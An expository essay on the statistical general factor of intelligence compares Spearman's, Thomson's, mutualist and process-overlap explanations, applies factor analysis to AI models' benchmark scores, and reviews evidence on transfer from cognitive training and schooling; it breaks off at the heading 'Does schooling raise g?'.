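Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that tests can correlate without any general cause. Imagine 100 independent elements, which might be small skills, habits or pieces of knowledge. Because they are independent, a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Each test draws at random on half of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in that half. Two tests with 50 elements each will share 25 on average, so their expected correlation is

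25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

The same thing happens if someone throws some dice, leaves half on the table and throws the rest again. The two totals correlate at 0.5 because half the dice are unchanged. One total predicts only a quarter of the variance in the other, since 0.5² = 0.25.

In general, if two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of N elements, they share p₁p₂N on average, and their expected correlation is

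p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

Tests that use 81%, 64% and 49% of the elements will therefore correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. These are the same correlations that one factor produced with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

Thomson's original demonstration assigned elements to tests deliberately rather than at random. He designed ten imaginary tests with 145 elements, of which 109 belonged to one test each and 36 to between two and five tests, so no element was common to all ten. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce the scores of 36 imaginary boys, and the results met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson calculated that researchers would need more than a thousand subjects to begin to distinguish his table of correlations from one that did contain a general factor.

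Spearman objected that the elements had a prearranged pattern. Thomson replied that this was irrelevant, because the criterion could not distinguish such a pattern from a general factor. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction.

Tredoux makes a more serious objection to the later, random version. If any element can contribute to any test, he argues, each element is already a small piece of general ability, and the fractions p are equivalent to loadings. He also doubts that a mind could divide a complex problem among independent elements without something to coordinate them. That doubt is a good reason not to treat the model as a literal description of the brain. It is less clear that the elements are pieces of g, because people with the same total could be strong in quite different elements, whereas in Spearman's theory people with the same g have the same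 amount of the same thing.

Van der Maas and colleagues report three other objections, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements;
- scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly;
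- brain damage can impair one specific ability, whereas the loss of shared elements should do general harm.

The objections about narrow and unrelated tests rest on the assumption that psychologists can tell which elements a task uses by looking at it. The objection about brain damage depends on how the elements are laid out in the brain. Even if Thomson was right, an injury that destroyed elements used by only one kind of task would impair only that kind of task.

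### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities become correlated because each helps others grow. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clear water tend to have more fish and plants, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would look for ways that water, fish and plants affect each other. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn let the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

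Their model describes the growth of each ability xᵢ by

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The number aᵢ sets how fast the ability grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that it gets from ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose there are only two abilities, memory and reasoning, and half the final level of each is added to the other's limit. A child with a limit of 6 for both will reach 12 in both, because 12 = 6 + 0.5 × 12. Another child, with a limit of 12 for memory and 6 for reasoning, will reach 20 in memory and 16 in reasoning. She reasons better than the first child only because her memory is better. If the limits vary independently from child to child, with equal spread, the final abilities correlate at 0.8 even though there was no general ability at the start.

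Some pairs of abilities can compete instead of helping each other. For example, time spent becoming an expert at chess can't be spent on other things. Van der Maas and colleagues found that the positive manifold remained even with a good deal of such competition. However, the weights must not be too large, or the abilities grow without limit.

The main difficulty is establishing how large the model's weights are. Examples of mutual help are easy to find, but to explain g the effects must be common and strong enough across very different abilities. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) concluded in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if the model is accurate, there is no point in searching the genes or the brain for g.

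### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, also reject the inference from a general factor to a general ability. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), a test draws on several general processes that control attention and on others specific to its domain. Burgoyne (2022) describes the theory as a modern version of sampling. All tests draw on the same pool of general processes, so all the correlations are positive. Similar tests cluster because only tests of the same ability or content area also share specific processes.

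A simplified example shows how this produces a hierarchy. Suppose that each test uses 6 of 12 general processes and 4 of the 8 processes specific to its area, and that all the processes are independent and equally important. Two verbal tests share 3 general and 2 verbal processes on average, so they correlate at 5/10 = 0.5. A verbal test and a spatial test share only the 3 general processes, so they correlate at 0.3. Factor analysis would find a general factor and a factor for each area, although no single process appears in every test.

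Kovacs and Conway (2019) infer that IQ is an index of specific abilities, not a measure of an underlying general one. Their theory would be difficult to distinguish from a single-cause explanation if people who were good at one of the general processes were nearly always good at the rest.

### What could tell the explanations apart

Better statistics on the same kind of test scores will probably not settle whether Spearman's or Thomson's model is right. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* considers whether the geometry of people's scores could distinguish them, since a few factors would confine the expected scores to a flat surface, but notes that random noise would move the observed scores off that surface in either model.

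It would be more informative to change one ability and see what happens to the others. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What connects two tests | Effect of improving at one task |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One quantity that both depend on | No effect on other tasks, unless the quantity itself has changed |
| Sampling | Elements that both happen to use | Gains on tasks that use the improved elements |
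| Mutualism | Help that each ability gives to the other | Gradual growth in the abilities that it supports |
| Process overlap | General processes, and specific ones within an area | Wide gains from a better general process, narrow gains from a better specific one |

Training experiments come closest to testing these predictions, but their results can be hard to interpret because people may improve by learning tricks unrelated to the ability in question. For example, Schmiedek and colleagues found that months of practice weakened the correlation between working memory and reasoning. This might mean that the two abilities had become less closely related, or only that people had begun to do the practised tasks differently.

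Evidence from child development can also help distinguish mutualism from a single cause. In mutualism, abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they grow, whereas a single cause should make them correlated from the beginning. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism can explain why scores in early childhood poorly predict later intelligence. But a single cause that changed as children grew up could also explain this, as could tests that measured different things in toddlers and teenagers.

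The dispute was still active in 2025 and 2026. Tredoux defends Spearman on conceptual grounds and argues that assuming many small g's is no better than assuming one. Krakauer treats a causal g as a theoretical possibility, and sampling, mutualism and process overlap as ways to accept the statistic without such a cause. Neither reports a new experiment on people. Researchers have not identified a single quantity responsible for the correlations, which counts against the simplest form of the single-cause theory, but none of the alternatives has yet ruled it out. The explanations could also all be partly right, since abilities that share processes could still help each other grow.

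### What g shows about distance

Among the boys Spearman tested, the ability to distinguish tones correlated at 0.66 with classics but only at 0.40 with music. By this measure, distinguishing tones is closer to classics than to music, though learning more Latin is unlikely to help a boy hear finer differences between tones. The same boys could have tended to do well at both because of a general ability, a set of shared elements, or simply the care with which they approached any test.

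A correlation between scores in two domains is compatible with almost any distance between the domains for an individual learner. If the correlation comes from shared elements that people learn, someone who has mastered one domain already knows part of the other. If it comes from a fixed capacity to learn, that person may still have nearly all of the second domain to learn, but will probably learn it faster than most people.

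## Correlations among AI models' benchmark scores

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis on AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. If the scores all correlate positively, factor analysis will extract a general factor from them, as it does from schoolboys' marks. Unlike Spearman's schoolboys, however, each AI model is designed to improve on its predecessors and, as Krakauer points out, optimised against benchmarks its developers already know.

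In one of the first such studies, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) lists these as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that pairs of these tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and that the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters (mainly the network's weights), the usual measure of a model's size. According to Krakauer, the factor accounts for about 66% of the variance. The 85% that Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute to the same paper comes from a 2023 preprint on 1,232 models.

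The number of factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for how many to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep every component that accounts for more variance than one average test. In parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, they generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a component only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding component in the random data. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues (2026) used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variance explained to extract eight factors from 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks.

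### One dominant dimension

Most recent studies find one dimension that is much larger than the rest. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the company's leaderboard, with complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations (a model can appear at several levels of reasoning effort). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks that require software tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average.

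Two other studies draw on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked thousands of freely downloadable models until March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 of these models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which language models once did worse than people. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The correlation reached 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling attributes from a list, but was only 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's six main scores for 4,576 models.

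Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers the most varied tests in its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The post analyses the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of total variance, 74.5% of common variance |
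| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half of total variance |

The percentages are not all directly comparable, because some are shares of total variance and others are shares of common variance. Total variance covers all the differences between models' scores, while common variance covers only the part the tests share. If tests share 60% of their variance and one factor accounts for 75% of that, the factor accounts for 45% of total variance. Epoch AI's lower figure may partly reflect its choice of tests, which include understanding videos, operating a computer and playing games. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which tends to reinforce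 existing patterns.

Sha and Zhao summarise all the components in one number, the effective dimensionality:

ED = 1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of the variance that component i accounts for. Six equal shares give an ED of 6, and a single component with all the variance gives 1. The six leaderboard scores have an ED of 1.7.

A benchmark's subjects are a poor guide to its ED. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge in 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the models' scores by subject have an ED of only 1.1. A person would have to study each subject separately for years, but language models learn about all of them from the same mass of text, so a model that knows more of one usually knows more of the others. BigCodeBench covers only practical coding and has an ED of 29. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Sha and Zhao calculated the 29 from individual problems, and averaging many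 questions into a subject score hides the variation between them. MMLU-Pro's ED is 6.8 when calculated from individual questions. Sha and Zhao also found that only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions exceed what random data would produce.

### Predicting hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos approached the same structure in a more practical way, by measuring how well a few scores predict the rest. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers report different tests, so only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23%) were available. The researchers estimated the rest by matrix completion, which uses patterns in the known entries of a table to fill in the gaps. After rescaling the scores, their method adds together four things:

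- the overall average score;
- how far this model is usually above or below that average;
- how far scores on this benchmark are usually above or below it;
- a correction for this particular combination of model and benchmark.

The correction comes from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. If the model's numbers are 2 and −1 and the benchmark's are 3 and 4, the correction is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. A computer searches for the numbers that best fit the known scores.

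Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. From five well-chosen benchmarks, they predicted the rest of a model's results with a median error of 3.93 points. They also predicted the scores of 27 newer models from five results each, using only data from before each model's release, with a median error of 4.83 points.

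They chose the number of dimensions by testing how well different numbers predicted hidden scores. Two dimensions gave the smallest error, so they describe the table as effectively two-dimensional. But with three-quarters of the scores missing, even a real third dimension could be too weak to estimate, and including it would make the predictions worse. They also found that two components explained more than 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no gaps. But those parts ranged from 4 benchmarks and 42 models to 13 benchmarks and 6 models, and with so few benchmarks or models, further dimensions had little chance of appearing.

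Good predictions of benchmark scores can save the cost of running every benchmark, but they do not show that training a model for one benchmark would improve its score on another.

### The smaller dimensions

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, after the general one, was only barely larger than chance would produce. Long tasks done with tools, such as office work on a computer, had positive weights on this component. Understanding videos and solving the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of advanced math problems, had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and suggests that it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

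Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar in their own data. Four of the five models at one end of their second dimension are versions of Claude. Competition mathematics is at the opposite end, but so are tasks that require a model to search the web on its own, so the dimension does not simply contrast mathematics with independent work. They cite research that relates this dimension to how much developers trained each model on the kind of task in the benchmark.

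Zhu tested whether the four economic benchmarks, which imitate professional work and tool use, measure a separate ability. Under the rule chosen in advance, they do not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. But when Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others, three factors explained 81% of the variance in the missing scores, while a simple average explained 77%. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better than the three factors, but those methods were less accurate overall.

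Benchmark scores therefore probably have more than one dimension, but the others are small, and researchers do not yet agree on what they represent.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and then began to break up. He divided the models by release date and analysed each group's scores separately on four benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

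| Release dates | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through many steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models did especially well where long reasoning matters, while others did better on tests of broad recall.

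Four models are far too few to establish this. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated and their scores normally distributed, the first component would explain between half and two-thirds of the variance on average, because it is easy to find a direction that fits so few points. The observed 64% is within that range. Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor. Strong models were also approaching full marks on some of these benchmarks. If every model scores between 95% and 97%, chance determines their order and the correlations fall, even if the models differ in ability.

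Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but removing the component would by itself produce almost exactly this average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. Each model's five remaining scores must then add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

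The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science questions still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs may well share something beyond the general factor, though the sample is small.

### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the improvements at once.

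The deep reading resembles Spearman's theory that tests correlate because of a single common cause. The contingent reading goes further than Thomson's theory, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same elements. Under the contingent reading, two tests could correlate strongly even if they shared no elements, just as a school that hires better teachers in every subject will improve its results in both French and physics.

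The two readings imply very different distances between domains. Suppose that making a model good at law, medicine or engineering costs $100 million if the model starts with no training in any of them. In a deep world, a developer who has paid for law gets the other two almost free, while in a contingent world all three cost $300 million in total, even though the finished models could have identical scores.

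Epoch AI finds precedents for both the contingent and the deep reading. AlphaGo, which could play only Go, fits the contingent reading. Early language models fit the deep one, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text was enough to overtake specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, although the benefits of that material might still spread well beyond those industries.

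### Why pooled scores cannot decide

Suppose researchers give a coding test and a law test to two generations of models, with the same number of models in each. The older generation averages 20 on both tests and the newer one averages 80. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and the two tests' scores are uncorrelated.

The overall average is 50, so each generation's average is 30 points away from it. The gap between the generations therefore contributes 30² = 900 to the variance of each test, and the differences within generations contribute 10² = 100. The gap also contributes 900 to the covariance, which measures how far the two scores move together, while the differences within generations contribute nothing. The correlation across all the models is

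900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9.

The first component accounts for (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 95% of the variance, and the ED is about 1.1. Someone analysing the pooled scores would report a dominant general factor, even though coding and law scores are unrelated among models of the same generation. The scores would look the same whether the rise from 20 to 80 came from one improvement that helped with both subjects or from two separate projects.

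The correlation also depends on how much progress the sample covers. If the newer generation had averaged 40 instead of 80, each generation would be only 10 points from the overall average. The correlation would then be 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5, even though coding and law would be related in the same way.

Real benchmark scores also contain a strong trend over time. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of five benchmarks. When he removed a straight-line trend, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. In both studies, a substantial general factor remained after the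 adjustment.

The correlation that remains after adjusting for release date could still be contingent, because some developers who release models in the same month have more computing power, data and staff than others, and can put more into every domain. But if the general factor disappeared after the adjustment, that would not refute the deep reading. Suppose that one ability underlies the scores on both tests, but models of the same age hardly differ in it. If it contributes 4 to the variance of each test and unrelated peculiarities contribute 96, the correlation within a generation is only 4 / 100 = 0.04. Zhu makes the related point that the trend over time includes real progress, so removing it also removes some of the ability that researchers want to measure.

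### Size, training data and related models

Model size raises the same difficulty. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of parameter count on scores for each of his 19 tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the pattern but far from all of it. In a deep world, a larger network might be what gives a model more of the single ability, so removing the effect of size might also remove part of the ability.

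Kearns argues that the dominant factor in his data, which accounts for 72% of the common variance, is largely a stand-in for model size. He added size to his statistical model and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near the top and bottom of a test. The analysis then produced factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. However, rescaling the scores without adding size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling alone is enough to split the dominant factor. When Zhu tried a similar rescaling on the Artificial Analysis data, the first factor's share rose to 92%. Because the percentages depend so much on how the scores are scaled, small differences between studies mean little.

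The choice of models can reverse a correlation. In Sha and Zhao's study, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning through long written problems) correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models do better on both tests, which can hide a negative correlation among models that are more alike.

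Developers also train models on overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer notes. Adding more of this text usually adds some chemistry and some law, so a model's knowledge of both will increase even if learning one doesn't help it learn the other. Pupils who had read different amounts of the same encyclopaedia would show a similar pattern.

Many models are also closely related. Sha and Zhao's collection contains more than 8,400 model evaluations but only about 700 model families. Adapted copies of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so thousands of entries provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. When Zhu kept only one entry for each underlying model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

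Noise in the benchmarks, by contrast, makes domains look further apart than they are. In *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), models' estimated abilities on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, correlate at 0.80. Few domains are closer than these two, yet Zhu's quite different benchmarks correlate almost as strongly on average. The paper also uses ten benchmarks for models at an earlier stage of training, most of which correlate highly with each other. The main exception is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing obscures much of the difference between models.

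### How to separate the two readings

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that could not have been covered in models' training, to see whether its scores correlate with general capability. They should correlate in a deep world but not in a contingent world, because no developer has trained models for that ability. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that tests get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make the unusual benchmarks people hear about a biased sample.

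Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with three tests developed for people. In Raven's matrices, the model has to complete a pattern. In the second test, it has to search boxes for hidden tokens without repeating itself, and in the third, it has to work out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep reading. With so few models, however, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. Psychologists have also written about these tests for decades, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

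By contrast, the version of Raven's matrices that uses pictures correlated at only 0.09 with the general average, though it correlated at 0.87 across six models with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles. This could mean that abstract visual reasoning is a separate ability, or that the models had trouble seeing the pictures, since they generally did worse when given a task as an image instead of text. Even if all ten models were included, the 95% confidence interval around 0.09 would run from about −0.57 to 0.68.

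Researchers can also control for more confounding factors. Zhu's August 2026 study controls for release date and, in a smaller sample of 58 models, for training compute. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026) examines whether common-sense scores predict performance on other language tasks after controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. It did not find enough evidence that common sense adds anything to broader capability, but it had too few models to rule this out. For some tasks, common-sense scores did help predict the results of held-out model families.

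These adjustments can rule out particular alternative explanations, but each study still compares finished models that differ in many ways. A more decisive method is to start with identical copies of one model, train each copy further in a single domain, and test all of them in the other domains. The copies then have the same age, size, developer and earlier training. Suppose the original model scores 50 in each of coding, law and chemistry, and one copy receives extra training in coding.

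| | Coding | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Afterwards, if the world is deep | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Afterwards, if it is contingent | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Afterwards, if it is between the two | 70 | 58 | 53 |

These scores are hypothetical. Real tests differ in difficulty, so even if they all relied on a single ability, improving it would not raise every score by the same amount. The size of the gains in law and chemistry would still show how far the benefits of coding practice extend beyond coding for this model at this starting point.

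The experiment would not show whether the original model's abilities in the three subjects came from one source, because pretraining had already covered all three. To find that out, researchers would have to train models from scratch with one subject left out of the data, then measure how much less training a model needs to learn that subject if it has already learned the others.

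## Training people in one domain and testing them in another

Researchers can assign volunteers at random to practise different tasks, so that the groups are alike on average in ability, schooling and motivation. If one group practises memory tasks and its reasoning improves more than the other group's, the practice is the likely cause. A correlation between memory and reasoning can't show that practising one improves the other, because both may depend on something that practice leaves unchanged.

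### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) reported some of the earliest training experiments in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one, people practised marking every word containing both e and s on a page until they were much faster, and took other word-marking tests before and after this practice. In another, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. With one exception, they improved more at estimating the areas of similar shapes than of different ones.

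The two psychologists concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. For example, someone who has learned what 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle or any other shape with it, and someone who notices that her guesses of area are usually too low can raise them for every shape. Thomson later used a similar idea of shared elements to explain why test scores correlate.

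They also suspected that estimating areas was made up of separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for areas of 42. That jump could be due to chance, since there were only ten guesses at each size, but most of the other sets of guesses contained more such jumps than chance would explain.

Thorndike and Woodworth tested only six people. Their theory is also hard to refute, because it gives no independent way to list a task's elements. Whenever training transfers, someone can find a shared element afterwards.

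### How far is far transfer?

Psychologists call transfer near when the practised task and the test are similar, and far when they are not. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed much of the long argument about far transfer on the vagueness of this distinction. They proposed nine dimensions for describing transfer. Three concern the content: the skill itself, the kind of improvement, and how much the person has to remember without help. The other six concern the context: subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and modality (for example, speech or writing).

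Suppose a pupil learns in physics to change one variable at a time. She might use the same skill in chemistry the next day, or at home three years later to find out which food gives her a rash. The second case is farther from the physics lesson in subject, place, time and purpose. Barnett and Ceci therefore consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Most of the experiments below test people within weeks, on tasks that resemble laboratory tests, so they cover only a small part of this range.

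### Working-memory training

Working memory looked like a promising ability to train because it correlates strongly with reasoning. Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, used a task called dual n-back. A person sees a series of positions on a screen while hearing a series of letters, and must notice when the current position or letter matches the one n steps earlier. As the person improves, the program increases n.

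According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), participants trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They then did better than untrained people on pattern-completion tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Training accounted for 7% of the variance in these scores, which corresponds to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. Participants who trained for more days gained more.

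The untrained people were a passive control group, which takes the tests twice and does no training in between. Comparing trainees with this group corrects for the benefit of retaking a test, but not for a placebo effect. People who have trained for weeks may expect to do better and try harder. An active control group spends the same time on a different task that seems equally worthwhile, which should produce similar expectations. If trainees gain 6 IQ points, active controls 5 and passive controls 3, then 3 of the trainees' points come from retaking the test, 2 from taking part in a programme and 1 from the training itself. With only passive controls, the training would appear to add 3 points.

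Later studies with active controls did not reproduce the result:

- In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back or of a task that required them to track moving objects. Both groups kept their gains on the practised task for at least six months, but neither improved more than untrained people on anything else.
- Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, compared five weeks of dual n-back with processing-speed training in 57 adults aged 30 to 60. They found no improvement in working memory, speed or fluid intelligence, and a further statistical analysis favoured the absence of an effect.
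- *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017) describes a randomised trial of six weeks' training with both active and untrained controls. Several scores rose, but by similar amounts in every group, as they would if people simply benefited from taking the tests again.

A trial with 57 people could easily miss an effect of half a standard deviation, so none of these failures is decisive on its own, but together they make a large effect unlikely.

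Supporters of the training point to other positive studies. *How to build better memory training games* (2015) attributes some of the disagreement to differences in training schedules, tests and individuals, and notes that people who do better on the training task tend to gain more on fluid intelligence. But this is a correlation within the trained group, and it would also appear if some people tried harder at both the training and the final test.

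### Brain training on a large scale

The neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues published a much larger experiment in 2010. Scientific American's *No gain from brain training* reports that 11,430 volunteers aged 18 to 60 completed it. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, and another practised memory, attention, spatial tasks and mathematics. An active control group used the internet to answer obscure questions.

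Alzforum's *Brain Training Falls Short in Big Online Experiment* reports that after six weeks, the largest gain on the four tests of general cognition was 0.35 standard deviations, and that the controls improved by similar amounts. In *cognitive training doesn’t work (much, if at all)*, Yarkoni quotes an example from the study in which the second group's memory for digits grew by three-hundredths of a digit. At that rate, it would take almost four years of practice to remember one more digit. The controls, who had not practised memory, gained two-tenths of a digit.

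SharpBrains' *Scientific critique of BBC/ Nature Brain Training Experiment* (2010) objects that the amount of practice varied widely between volunteers, and that scores on one test did show a small effect, about as large as some drugs have. The variation in practice is a fair concern, but the small effect is less persuasive because people who looked up trivia improved about as much.

In two surveys with 60,222 participants, Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (*A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, 2019) found that people who said they used brain training had no advantage in memory, reasoning or verbal ability. This is weaker evidence, because people who worry about their memory may be more likely to take it up.

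Results for older adults are more mixed. In a trial described in The Psychologist, 40 sessions of listening exercises raised scores on most of the untrained tests by an average of about 0.23 standard deviations, while an active control group showed no similar gain. In *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* (2017), Souders, Boot and colleagues gave 60 people either training games or word and number puzzles for a month. The only hint of transfer was on the test most like the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), 103 older adults spent three months on a commercial training app or a control activity. The app's users improved on every task they practised but gained no more than the controls on tasks they had not practised.

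Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, note that several meta-analyses found little or no transfer from computerised training to real-world skills. In their review, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) conclude that the benefits of chess and music lessons, like those of cognitive training, spread little to tests that don't directly use what people learned.

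### Schooling raises IQ

Schooling has a clearer effect. People who stay in school longer have higher IQs on average, but this could be because more able children stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets with 615,812 people, all from studies that used one of three designs intended to address this problem.

| Comparison | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year (95% interval) |
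|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the school-leaving age | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.2) |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 (4.2 to 6.3) |

Changes in school-leaving laws probably give the best evidence that schooling has a lasting effect on IQ. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory school, but some municipalities did so earlier than others. Researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in when their municipality made the change. If such a reform raises average schooling by half a year and average IQ by one point, the estimated effect is two points per year of schooling. This estimate applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left school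 earlier.

The 1.2-point estimate is less secure. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) questions whether higher education has any effect once researchers allow for errors in the first test. If two 18-year-olds both score 110 and only one goes to university, the student is more likely to have scored below her true ability, because universities also select for ability in other ways. She will then tend to score higher on a later test even if university adds nothing.

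The 5.2-point estimate comes from children still at school. Lövdén and colleagues suggest that part of this benefit fades in the first years after people leave. In the studies of law changes, however, the effect was no smaller at age 71 than at age 18.

The gains also extend beyond the facts taught in school. In the law-change studies, a year of school added 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and speed. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) compared 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling raised working memory and fluid intelligence as well as acquired knowledge.

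None of these studies has an active control group like those in brain-training studies. Expecting to do well is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for decades, but skill at taking tests might. Lövdén and colleagues also suggest that school may help partly by keeping children away from harmful jobs or unemployment.

### Does schooling raise g?

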